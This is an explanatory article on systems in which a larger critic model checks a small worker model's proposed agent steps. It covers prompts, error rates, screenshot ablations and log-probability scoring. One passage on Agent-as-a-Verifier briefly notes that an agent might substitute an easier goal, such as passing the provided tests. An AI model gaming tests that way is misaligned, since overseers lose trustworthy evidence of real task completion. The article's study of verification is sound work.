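# Using a stronger model as a critic to check a weaker model's proposed actions

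## How a large model came to check a small model's steps

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a web browser. Large models make better agents than small ones, but they are slow and expensive to run, and a long task can take dozens of steps. Many of those steps are routine, so engineers have started to split the work. A small, cheap model (the worker) drafts the next step, and a model that is usually larger (the critic) accepts or rejects the draft. The large model writes the step itself only if the critic rejects the draft (the fallback).

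In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for deep research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. In an invented example, a user wants to know who designed the railway station in the town where a certain poet was born, and the agent has already found the town. The worker writes a few sentences of reasoning and proposes a search for the town's name plus "railway station architect". Before the query goes out, the critic gets the recent steps and the draft, and must answer Yes or No to whether the agent is making progress. If the answer is Yes, the query goes to the search engine. If it is No, the large model reasons through the step from the start and writes its own version.

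(In DualSpec the small model drafts the searches, but most drafts for opening a page come from the large model with its reasoning switched off. Picking a link from a list turned out to need a capable model more than a long think.)

### What a step is, and what it costs to write one

The usual format of a step goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is reasoning in plain language and doesn't affect the outside world. An action interacts with the outside world. In one set-up, for example, a search action fetched the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article. An observation is the result of an action. All three are added to the context, the text the model reads before it writes the next step.

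So a bad step can affect the steps that follow. When Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failed runs by hand, they traced 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Ideally, a critic would catch problems like these.

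A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position t, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability p(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token and x_<t is all the text before it. To generate text, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. To get a verdict from the critic, the software can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token without picking one. If "Yes" has 0.85 and "No" has 0.10, with the other 0.05 spread over other tokens, the verdict favours acceptance, though much less strongly than at 0.99 against 0.001.

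Having a large model check a small model's draft saves time only if the large model can read a draft faster than it can write one, and on current hardware it can. Writing, called decoding, is slow because each new token depends on the one before, so K tokens take K sequential runs of the model. In each run, the chip has to load the model's weights (the billions of numbers produced by training) from memory to generate a single token. The arithmetic units spend much of that time idle, as the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Reading, called prefill, is faster because the chip processes all the tokens of an existing text in parallel and loads the weights once for all of them. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that in the model Qwen3, decoding moves roughly 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation as prefill does.

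A large model needs 300 runs to write a 300-token step, but only one to read it. That one run ends with probabilities for the next token, which give the Yes or No verdict. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *SpecReason*. Their system kept its earlier work on the context in memory, so each check meant reading only about 70 new tokens and took about as long as decoding one or two.

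Checking saves time and memory traffic, but it can increase the amount of arithmetic because two models now process the task. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) roughly halved the running time of customer-service tasks, while the estimated arithmetic rose by 30 to 38%. Their analysis also assumes a server that decodes for few users at once. With many users, each load of the weights serves many tokens even in decoding, so reading tokens has less of an advantage over generating them.

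### From tokens to steps to actions

Guessing first and checking afterwards is older than language models. A processor with spare capacity can predict which way a program will branch, start that work early, and discard the result if the prediction was wrong. *Beyond the Speculative Game* (Zhang, Liu and Song, 2024) describes how researchers applied this "speculative execution" to language models, with a fast drafter and a slower verifier.

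The best-known version is speculative decoding, described in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022). A small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model processes them all in one pass to compute its own probability p for each. The algorithm compares p with the small model's probability q. If p is at least as high as q, it keeps the token. If p is lower, it keeps the token with probability p/q, so a token with q = 0.6 and p = 0.3 is kept half the time. At the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is higher than q, in proportion to p − q.

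Under this rule, a given token can be output either as an accepted draft, with probability min(p, q), or as a replacement, with probability max(0, p − q). These add up to p, the probability the large model gives that token, so the output has exactly the distribution that the large model would have produced alone. A bad small model slows generation but doesn't change that distribution. Leviathan and colleagues got a speedup of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters.

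The same rule limits the possible gain. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* that the chance that a whole run of drafted tokens is right falls exponentially with its length. If each token has a 0.8 chance of being right, a run of five is entirely right about a third of the time and a run of twenty about 1% of the time. At that rate, the large model can't average more than five tokens per pass, no matter how long the drafts are.

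Liu and He (2026) note in *ConfSpec* that matching token by token also often rejects a continuation that means the same thing in other words. For example, an equation in plain characters and the same equation in typesetting code share few tokens, yet either works as a line of reasoning. Small models often have the right idea. Fu and colleagues found that over half of the steps of a 32-billion-parameter model had a counterpart with the same meaning in the drafts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

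In 2025 two systems moved from checking tokens to checking whole reasoning steps. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a process reward model, a separate model trained to score single steps of a solution. If the score is high enough, the system keeps the small model's step; otherwise the large model writes a new one. On benchmarks that were mostly mathematics, this took up to 4.4 times less arithmetic than running the large model alone. In SpecReason, which Pan and colleagues introduced a few months later, the large model itself grades each step from 0 to 9, and the system keeps the step if the grade reaches a threshold such as 7. Small models wrote between 37% and 80% of the steps, and the system ran 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone.

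Both systems deliberately gave up the guarantee that ties their output to what the large model would have written. If the grader gives a wrong step an 8, the step stays. Pan and colleagues argued that reasoning can tolerate such errors because models often correct their own mistakes a few lines later. They measured slightly higher accuracy than the large model's, mostly because small models are terser and the test capped the length of the answers. Liu and He reran SpecReason under their own conditions and found losses in accuracy.

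Matching the large model exactly isn't always the best goal, though, because it rules out doing better than the large model. In *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2025) studied cascades, a related arrangement that calls the large model only when the small model's confidence is low. Cascades sometimes beat the large model because the small one is better on some inputs.

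Designers of agent systems split over whether to keep this guarantee. *LEAP* (2026) keeps it. A small model predicts the large model's next action, and the system uses the prediction only if its tool and arguments match those in the action the large model then produces, so every action that runs is the large model's own. The large model still has to write every action, so the gain comes from doing work in parallel rather than reducing it. Matching also works poorly for web searches, where many different queries would do the same job.

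In March 2026, DualSpec applied the critic to agents' actions. It replaced SpecReason's single-digit score with a finer one computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which Pan and colleagues had suggested as future work. Zhong and colleagues report speedups of 1.33 to 3.28 times on three research benchmarks, with accuracy close to the large model's. They used a setting meant to send about a fifth of the steps back for rewriting.

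Two later systems changed what the critic reviews and which model acts as critic. Wang and colleagues have the large model review several steps at once. Their worker can look things up freely, but any action that would change something, such as a customer's order, waits for the review. Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Vanguard*, replaced the large model as critic with a third model, which looks at the screenshot and returns a probability that the drafted action is right. The large model runs only after a rejection. With this judge choosing among four drafts per step, a worker with 2 billion parameters was at least as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter model it replaced. They write that "Everything then depends on the judge", which is also true of the other critic-based systems.

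### Is judging easier than producing?

All of these critics rest on the assumption that judging a step is easier than proposing one. Liu and He give the usual argument, that a model proposing a step has to find a good one among a huge number of possible texts, while a model judging it chooses between two answers. Wang and colleagues say, more cautiously, that checking is "often easier".

The hardware reasons above strongly support the claim that judging a step is faster than writing one. The claim that judging is also easier to get right is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to be wary of it for agents. DualSpec's critic answers without reasoning first, whereas the large model would reason before writing the step itself, so judging has to be easier by enough to make up for the missing reasoning. The judge in ConfSpec has a simpler job than most critics, because it sees the large model's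 version of the step next to the draft and only has to decide whether the two mean the same. DualSpec's critic has nothing to compare the draft with. Mao and colleagues add a problem specific to screens, which is that a step can read well but click on something that isn't there, and a critic that sees only text can't detect this.

Pan and colleagues checked their grader against Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, on competition mathematics. The grades correlated with Math-Shepherd's scores, especially for poor steps. This is mildly encouraging, but both models can be wrong, so their agreement doesn't prove that the grades are correct.

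### The two errors

To test the hypothesis, Mao and colleagues count a step as correct if the facts it takes from the input are right, its action or computation is right, and it agrees with the goal and the earlier steps. Several different drafts of a step can meet this definition, as with the search queries.

A critic can then go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a wrong draft that it accepts, and a false rejection is a right draft that it rejects. Take 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are right, and a critic that accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.)

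| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong drafts | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong drafts that the critic accepts, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The false rejection rate is the share of right drafts that it rejects, 80 of 800, or 10%. The intervention rate is the share of all steps that the critic rejects and the large model rewrites, 220 of 1,000, or 22%.

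A false rejection mostly wastes time by replacing a step that was fine, which happens in 80 of the 220 rewrites. A false acceptance does more harm, because the wrong step runs and stays in the context, where every later step builds on it.

Of the 780 drafts the critic accepts, 60 are wrong, or 7.7%. Without a critic, 20% would be wrong, so this one helps a good deal even though it misses almost a third of the errors. But the 7.7% depends on the worker as much as on the critic. If the worker is right only half the time, the same critic accepts 450 right drafts and 150 wrong ones, so a quarter of the accepted drafts are wrong. If the worker is right 95% of the time, 1.7% of them are wrong.

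The intervention rate is even less informative about the critic. A critic that rejected 220 of the original 1,000 drafts at random would have the same 22% rate, and about 156 of the 780 drafts it accepted would be wrong.

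## What the critic is shown and asked

How many wrong actions a critic approves depends partly on the model and partly on what it is shown and asked. Most systems show it the user's task, the history of earlier actions and results, and the proposed action. They differ on whether to include the worker's reasoning for that action, and differ even more in what they ask the critic. It can judge whether the run is going well or whether the proposed action is right, and the same action can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

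### DualSpec's prompt

The critic prompt that Zhong and colleagues print in their appendix is only a few lines long. It is headed as an audit of the trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps so far. The critic reviews the recent steps, decides whether the agent is making "NEW PROGRESS", and should answer No on any of three grounds:

- **Stagnation:** the agent is repeating similar queries or going back to the same pages.
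- **Ungrounded answer:** the search results don't support the final answer.
- **Laziness or drift:** the queries are nested, vague or irrelevant to the user's goal.

The last line asks whether the trajectory is "HEALTHY and PROGRESSING", and the critic may answer only Yes or No.

These grounds for rejection don't cover every bad draft. The second applies only when the agent gives its final answer, and the third only to searches. If the worker proposes opening a page, only stagnation applies, so a draft that picks the wrong link should pass if the agent hasn't opened that link before. Mistakes in the reasoning, such as a misread date, aren't on the list. A large model may reject such drafts anyway, because "healthy" is vague enough to cover almost anything.

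The printed prompt is mostly about the run, but in the main text Zhong and colleagues describe the critic as judging the draft. It assesses whether any drafted reasoning is coherent and whether the proposed action is useful for making progress.

In the railway station example, suppose the page the agent has just read says that the poet was born in one town and died in another. The worker mixes up the two towns and proposes a search for the architect of the station in the second. The run has gone well so far, and the query is new, specific and about a railway station. None of the three grounds applies, which makes Yes the likely answer to the printed question. A critic that has to judge the reasoning should say No, because the reasoning contradicts the page. If the critic says Yes, the agent researches the wrong station.

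The critic can also reject a good draft. Suppose the agent has just run three nearly identical searches, and the worker now correctly proposes opening the town archive's page about the station. The draft deserves a Yes when judged by itself. But the recent steps show looping, which the prompt lists first among its reasons to reject, so the critic may well answer No. The large model would then reason at length about a step that was fine.

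Zhong and colleagues don't compare the two questions, so it is unclear how often the answers would lead to different verdicts. They checked the critic by comparing whole runs that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones. That suits a question about trajectories, but it doesn't show how well the critic picks out a single bad step.

The audit does have an advantage in catching loops. Nobody can spot a loop from a single step, because each query in it may be sensible on its own.

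Spotting loops may not take a 72-billion-parameter critic, though, since a few lines of ordinary code can catch exact repeats of a query or an address. For the second ground, *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) used code to check whether the final answer occurs anywhere in the text the tools returned. In the pilot study, an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model answered none of ten hard questions without checks. With checks, it answered eight and declined the other two. Across the study, plain code made eight of the nine corrections without calling a model. The study was tiny (47 runs), and the checks were combined with other controls on the agent's loop, which may account for some of the improvement. Code would also miss a query that the worker has reworded, which is presumably why DualSpec's prompt refers to "similar" queries.

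### One action or several

Mao and colleagues ask the critic about the action directly. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, their question begins "Is this the correct next action toward completing the task?" The critic must also check that the action uses the right element on the screenshot and that any typed or selected value is right. They wrote the question to make the critic compare the step with the input rather than judge how plausible the step sounds. In the example of the two towns, a question like this would at least direct the critic to the mistake.

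The phrase "the correct next action" suggests that there is only one. That's reasonable for a web form, where the next field to fill in is often obvious, but odd for a search query.

Wang and colleagues ask their critic about up to eight steps at once. The critic returns the number of steps, counting from the start of the draft, that form a justified continuation of the task. It stops before the first unjustified step because the worker chose every later step after seeing the results of the earlier ones. If step three looks up the wrong customer, step four may be a good action for that customer and still be useless. The critic also gives a reason for the rejection and, if it can, a replacement action.

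Their customer service prompt is far longer than DualSpec's, and much of it lists things the critic shouldn't reject, apparently to prevent false rejections. The critic shouldn't reject a draft for asking the customer for a missing booking number, even though that doesn't finish the request, or for a lookup that hasn't found the right reservation yet. If the company's policy allows two outcomes, the critic shouldn't reject the draft for picking one unless the conversation and the policy clearly call for the other. Other rules are strict. The critic must assume a proposed booking change will really happen, and may accept it only if a sentence in the policy supports it. It must also judge each action by the evidence available beforehand, so that a lucky result doesn't excuse a bad decision.

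These detailed rules are specific to one kind of work. For their other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues kept the structure of the prompt but filled in each benchmark's policies and tools. DualSpec's three grounds would also need rewriting for anything other than web research.

### Comparing the draft with the large model's own action

Systems such as LEAP accept a draft only if it matches the large model's own action, which avoids having to judge whether the draft is good. But a match is hard to define. If the worker searches for "Springfield railway station architect" and the large model would have searched for "who designed Springfield station", an exact comparison rejects the draft, although both queries would probably find the same pages. A looser comparison needs a similarity measure, often from another model, and a threshold.

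Zhong and colleagues have good evidence that different queries can be equally useful. They had a small model, with reasoning, write all of a large-model agent's searches and nothing else. The small model's queries didn't perfectly match the large model's, but accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, stayed at 63.1% for one pair of models and 29.1% for another. The 103 questions were too few to rule out a small loss, but a system that accepted only matching queries would have rejected many searches that did no measurable harm.

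Wang and colleagues tested a related rule on retail customer service, telling the critic to accept a step only if it exactly matched the step the critic would have taken. The estimated amount of arithmetic rose by 70%, because the large model kept rejecting and rewriting valid steps. The share of tasks solved also fell, from 87.7% to 82.5%. This drop is harder to explain, because a stricter rule hands more steps to the large model, which solved 88.6% of the tasks alone, and so should if anything have raised success. Some of the drop may be noise.

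Matching also assumes that the large model is right. In one Mind2Web task, the next step was to choose a computer's processor. Two of the worker's four drafts chose the right one, while the 8-billion-parameter model skipped ahead to the memory field. Vanguard's critic scored the right draft 0.97 and kept it. A matching rule would have rejected it in favour of the mistake. When both models make the same mistake, matching accepts it.

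Benchmarks often score actions by matching them to recorded ones. Mind2Web compares each action with a single recorded action, so a critic is marked down for accepting a valid alternative. This matters less for forms and menus than it would for searches, but the step-success figures below still somewhat understate how many steps were acceptable.

### What happens without the screenshot

A critic for web or phone tasks can in principle work from text alone. Mao and colleagues tested how much worse it does without the screenshot. They had the same critic score the same drafts three times, with the correct screenshot, with no screenshot, and with a screenshot from another task. For each condition, they set the threshold on separate data so that about the same share of steps went to the large model. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a right draft scores higher than a wrong one, and 0.5 is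 equal to guessing. AndroidControl is a benchmark of phone tasks.

| Screenshot given to the critic | Mind2Web: steps right | Mind2Web: AUROC | AndroidControl: steps right | AndroidControl: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 66.6% | 0.807 | 51.0% | 0.714 |
| None | 63.1% | 0.764 | 45.1% | 0.529 |
| Another task's | 60.8% | 0.673 | 35.0% | 0.544 |
| *(8B model working alone)* | 63.8% | | 48.8% | |

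Without the right image, the two models together do no better than the large model alone. On phones, a critic without a screenshot is close to chance at deciding which drafts to accept. On websites it still does fairly well, probably because it also gets a written list of the elements on the page. There is no such list for phones, and the proposed tap is normally drawn as a red circle on the screenshot, so without the screenshot the critic has only a pair of coordinates.

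Sometimes even the list isn't enough. In one Mind2Web step, the worker's drafts included typing a city into the departure field and typing it into the destination field. With the screenshot, the critic scored these 0.94 and 0.03, and the first was right. Without it, the critic accepted a click on the destination field at 0.75. (Mao and colleagues picked this example because it shows a large difference.)

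Showing the critic the wrong screenshot hurt the system more than showing it none. On AndroidControl, the system's score fell to 35.0%, compared with 32.4% for the small worker with no critic. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with figures, the critic rejected most steps when it was shown the figure from another problem, as one would hope. In the agent tests, the threshold held the share of rejections roughly constant, so the critic still had to choose among drafts, and it chose badly.

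The camera image made little difference on simulated household chores, where the system got 77.4% of steps right with the correct image and 76.7% without it. Most of the wrong options were impossible given what the robot had already done, such as picking something up with its hands full, and the critic could tell this from the list of earlier actions.

The list of earlier actions also matters on the web. When Mao and colleagues removed it from the critic's input on Mind2Web, success fell from 66.6% to 64.6%. A button that would normally be the right choice can be wrong if the agent has already pressed it.

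### Whether to show the worker's reasoning

DualSpec shows its critic the worker's reasoning whenever there is any. Wang et al. and Mao et al. don't show it to their critics on agent tasks.

There is a decent argument for showing the critic the worker's reasoning as well as its proposed action. If the critic accepts a draft, the reasoning goes into the context along with the action, and later steps may rely on it. A worker could misread a page and still propose a useful search. A critic that sees only the search would accept it, and the misreading would stay in the context. The reasoning can also explain an action that looks strange by itself.

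The argument against showing the critic the worker's explanation is that the worker is justifying its own action. A model that has confused two towns will fluently explain why it should search for the wrong one.

Mao and colleagues found on Mind2Web that showing the critic the reasoning behind each proposed action made it clearly worse. Success fell from 66.6% to 62.5%, and AUROC from 0.807 to 0.756. Removing the screenshot did slightly less harm. Of the 1,795 steps, the version with reasoning got 45 right that the normal version got wrong, and got 119 wrong that the normal version got right.

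They attribute the loss to persuasion, because a fluent justification makes a wrong action more convincing. That seems likely, but the test doesn't prove it. Any added paragraph might distract the critic, and they didn't try a neutral one. They also used one critic and one very small worker, which got only about 43% of steps right by itself. A better worker's reasoning might be more helpful.

Even so, this is the only direct test among these systems, and it counts against DualSpec's choice. It also suggests that DualSpec may accept searches more easily than page openings. Both have to clear the same threshold, but drafts for searches come with reasoning, which could raise their scores if it is persuasive, while most drafts for opening a page come without it.

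In mathematics the issue doesn't arise, since the reasoning *is* the step and there is nothing else to judge.

### Small changes to the question

On the same 1,795 steps, Mao and colleagues reversed the question to "Is this action a mistake?" and treated a low probability of Yes as support for the action. Success fell from 66.6% to 64.6%, though logically the reversal should make no difference.

Wording made a much bigger difference on ProcessBench, where the critic has to find the first wrong step in a solution to a maths problem. Mao and colleagues tried three wordings. In the first, they asked the critic whether the latest step is correct. In the second, they told it to check every computation itself and say whether all of them are exactly right. They label the third "error". The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the critic's performance on solutions with a mistake and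 solutions without one.

| Critic | "Correct" question | "Computations" question | "Error" question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's judge | 66.6 | 67.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.0 | 57.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 43.6 | 37.0 |

With the 32-billion-parameter model, the choice of question changes the score by 22 points, twice the gap between the two Qwen models on the "correct" question. Some of this difference may come from the threshold. Mao and colleagues set each threshold on GSM8K, whose problems are easier than those in the three sets averaged in the table, so a threshold that transfers badly would also lower the score.

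Results on the easy problems also didn't predict which wording would work best on the harder ones. For Vanguard's judge, the "error" question scored highest of the three on GSM8K (77.1) and the "computations" question lowest (58.9), but the order was reversed on the harder sets. Someone who chooses a question by trying a few versions on convenient examples could easily choose the wrong one.

### Letting the critic look things up

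All the critics described so far judge only from the context they are given. If the fact that makes an action wrong isn't there, they can't look it up. Some newer systems let the critic investigate first, usually with read-only calls, which fetch information without changing anything.

*ACCORD* (2026) describes a second agent that steps in before each write, meaning an action that changes something, such as sending a payment. This agent uses read-only calls to check the assumptions behind the write, such as that it involves the right person or that an account is in the expected state. An agent can also explore its surroundings at the start of a task, but it doesn't yet know which facts it will need. Compared with careful prompting plus exploration at the start, adding the checks before each write raised the share of completed tasks from 72.0% to 78.0% on one test set and by 2.2 points on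 another.

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks like these are misdirected. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came. The agent confirms the amount of the bill, confirms the guest list on the invitation, and sends out the requests. Both checks pass, but one guest had cancelled by text message, and nothing on the list of things to confirm would have led the agent to look there.

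Their method, BlackSwan, handles each write in three stages. The model first states what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, each tied to a particular value in the code it is about to run. Finally, it looks for evidence and must mark every item as true, false or impossible to settle before acting. Any item marked true blocks the action, and the model drafts another. The list comes before the evidence because, they argue, the model otherwise tends to raise only the worries it expects to dismiss.

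Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across nine simulated apps. On the harder set of tasks, with the model's reasoning mode on, the agent completed 58.4% without any checking, 63.5% with their rebuild of ACCORD, and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD's original figure was 69.8%, so the rebuild may understate its performance, but BlackSwan still leads the original figure by about 15 points. The same model proposes and checks the actions, so none of this gain comes from a stronger critic.

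Oh and colleagues also tested two parts of the design separately, with the reasoning mode off. They varied whether the model considers how the action could be wrong or what must be true for it to be right, and whether it writes its list down before looking.

| | List written first | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| How could it be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

The direction of the question made no difference without a written list, which helps explain why reversing Vanguard's question didn't help. A critic that answers in a single pass can't go and look for a cancelled guest, however the question is worded. Asking for faults seems to help only if the critic has to name them and then check.

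The two systems also handle unclear evidence differently. ACCORD's checker is instructed to "default to APPROVE" and blocks an action only if it confirms a violation. In Oh and colleagues' tests, it rejected 8.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 54.4% for BlackSwan. The difference is clearest on the action that ends a task. The usual error in failed tasks was a change the agent never made, and the last action is the final chance to notice it. BlackSwan rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD's checker rejected it slightly more often in successful tasks (4.1%) than in failed ones (1.8%).

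*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the critic run programs. One model breaks the agent's work into claims. Another draws up the requirements from the task alone, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't substitute an easier goal such as passing the provided tests. Other models then devise checks, run them and review the results. Fixed rules turn the results into a verdict, and a check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

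They first used it to pick the best of five finished runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks where some runs had succeeded and others had failed, it picked a successful run 30 times. The same underlying model did so 24 times when it scored only the written record of each run. This is fairly direct evidence that a critic judges better when it can look for itself than when it only reads the record, though the test covered whole runs and not single steps.

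They also attached the verifier to an agent while it worked. With the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 problems on a mathematics benchmark (up from 8), 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench (up from 63), and 45 of 50 on a security benchmark (up from 37). Some of the improvement may come from extra effort, because on the first two benchmarks the system sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a passing verdict, and the agent without the verifier was never sent back.

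Investigation adds both time and cost. The verifier made the agent take about ten times as long, and BlackSwan cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running the same agent unchecked, depending on the model. A critic that gathers evidence is slower than DualSpec's single read. ACCORD and BlackSwan limit this overhead by checking only writes, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. In web research almost every step is a read, so the same rule would leave nearly all of DualSpec's steps unchecked.

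## Turning a yes-or-no verdict into a continuous score

Zhong and colleagues turn the critic's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" into a single number, the verification score, and accept a draft if the score reaches a threshold. They do this because the simplest method, acting on whichever answer is more probable, treats a draft the critic barely favours the same as one it overwhelmingly favours. That method also leaves the person running the system no way to make the critic stricter without rewriting the prompt.

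### The log-probability margin

The score in DualSpec is the log-probability margin, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities:

s = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

Suppose the critic reads the search for the station's architect and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. "Yes" is four times as probable as "No", so the margin is s = ln 4 = 1.39. The margin is 0 when the two answers are equally probable and negative when "No" is more probable, so a threshold of 0 has the same effect as taking the more probable answer. With a threshold of 2, "Yes" has to be at least 7.4 times as probable as "No".

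The margin has an even simpler form. Before a language model has probabilities, it computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their total, Z:

P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / Z and P(No) = exp(z_No) / Z

Taking logarithms gives log P(Yes) = z_Yes − log Z and log P(No) = z_No − log Z. When we subtract the second from the first, log Z cancels:

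s = z_Yes − z_No

So the margin is just the difference between two logits, and the rest of the vocabulary has no effect on it.

Temperature, T, controls how random generated text is. The software divides every logit by T before the softmax, so the margin becomes (z_Yes − z_No) / T. Raising T from 1 to 2 halves every margin, so the drafts stay in the same order. But if the threshold stays at 1, the draft with a margin of 1.39 passes at T = 1 and fails at T = 2, where its margin is 0.69.

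To get back to a number between 0 and 1, we can put the margin through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Since exp(−s) is P(No) / P(Yes), this works out as

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

which in the example is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. This is the probability of "Yes" given that the answer is one of the two words. (Whether drafts that score 0.80 are right 80% of the time is a separate question, about calibration.) The logistic function always rises with s, so a threshold of 1.39 on the margin accepts exactly the same drafts as a threshold of 0.80 on this fraction. It makes no practical difference, then, that DualSpec sets its threshold on a margin and Vanguard on a probability.

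Zhong and colleagues also call the margin the "log-odds of acceptance", which is only approximately right. The log-odds of "Yes" compare its probability with that of everything else the critic might write, so in the example they are ln(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.94. They equal the margin only if the critic assigns no probability to tokens other than "Yes" and "No".

### What can go wrong when reading the probabilities

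A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has several tokens for the same word. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front can all be different tokens. Suppose the 0.72 in the example is the sum of 0.40 on "Yes" and 0.32 on the version with a space. Software that looks up only the first token computes a margin of ln(0.40 / 0.18) = 0.80 instead of 1.39, and at a threshold of 1 it rejects a draft it should have accepted.

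The remedy is to add up the probabilities of each word's variants before taking logarithms. Z still cancels, but temperature no longer just rescales the margin. It can also change which of two drafts scores higher, so it's safest to read the probabilities at a temperature of 1.

*Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) does this even though it generates text at a temperature of 0.7. It also switches off truncation, a common setting that discards improbable tokens before one is picked. With a typical cutoff, truncation keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of 95%. If a critic gave "Yes" 0.97 and "No" 0.02, "Yes" alone would reach that total, and "No" could be left with a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the margin would be infinite.

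Their verdicts are a tick and a cross instead of words, and the tokenizer they used splits each mark into two tokens. The first token alone might also be the start of some other symbol, so they had to multiply its probability by the probability of the second token given the first.

The margin can also be high when neither "Yes" nor "No" is a likely next token. If "Yes" has probability 0.04, "No" has 0.01 and other tokens have 0.95, the margin is 1.39, the same as before. This could happen with a model that has learned to reason before answering, since its most probable next token might be one that begins its reasoning. A low value of P(Yes) + P(No) indicates the problem, and a cautious system could then send the step to the large model.

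Cheng and colleagues measured this sum for a model with 1.7 billion parameters checking its own answers to competition maths problems. In the version trained to follow instructions, the two marks together had 0.9995 of the probability on average and never less than 0.94. In the version without that training, the average was 0.959 and the lowest value was 0.718. So the leftover is usually tiny for a model that follows instructions, but their prompt also ended with the heading "Verdict:", which leaves the model little else to write next. DualSpec's prompt only asks for "Yes" or "No", and Zhong and colleagues don't report how much probability went elsewhere or whether they added up spelling variants.

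Some of the sums exceeded 1, by as much as 0.057, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to rounding. They ran the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a logit between 16 and 32 can only be a multiple of one eighth, so the margin between two such logits is also a multiple of one eighth. This hardly matters unless a draft is very close to the threshold, but it means the "continuous" score can produce ties.

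All of this requires access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read every logit, as Zhong and colleagues could. Companies that sell the use of their models often return less. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 returned no probabilities.

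A short list of the most probable tokens is usually enough. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.99 and "No" isn't on the list, "No" can't be more probable than the lowest-ranked token listed. If that token has a probability of 0.0001, the margin in log probability between "Yes" and "No" is at least 9.2, which would exceed any sensible threshold.

If the critic's probabilities aren't available, one option is to ask it the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and use the fraction of yes answers as the score. This is a crude substitute. Even with 25 answers per draft, the estimate is typically off by about 0.08 if the true fraction is 0.80.

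### Grades, and the average of a grade

A written grade, such as SpecReason's grade from 0 to 9, works with any interface. But it allows only ten scores, and critics tend to use a few of them heavily. If a third of all drafted steps get a 7, raising the threshold from 7 to 8 sends that third to the large model too, with no setting in between.

Kwok and colleagues keep the grade but use the probabilities of all the grades instead of only the most probable one. For a task x and a piece of work y, the score is the expected grade:

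R(x, y) = Σ_g p(v_g | x, y) φ(v_g)

Here v_g is the token for grade g, p is the probability the model gives it, and φ turns the token into a number. Suppose a critic grades two drafts out of 5. It gives the first a 5 with probability 0.6, a 4 with 0.3 and a 3 with 0.1, and the second a 5 with probability 0.55, a 4 with 0.25 and a 2 with 0.20. The most probable grade is 5 for both drafts, but the expected grade is 4.5 for the first and 4.15 for the second.

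The yes-or-no score is a special case of the expected grade. If "Yes" counts as 1, "No" counts as 0 and no other answer is possible, the expected grade is P(Yes).

Kwok and colleagues use 20 grades and represent them with letters because a number such as 17 may take more than one token. They also average the result over several criteria and several repeats, so the full formula also sums over criteria and repeats, then divides by the number of criteria times the number of repeats.

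An expected grade can hide a difference that matters when deciding whether to accept a draft. On a scale of 1 to 9, a draft gets an expected grade of 5 if the critic puts all its probability on 5, or if it splits the probability equally between 1 and 9. The first result means the draft is probably mediocre, while the second means it is probably either very good or very bad.

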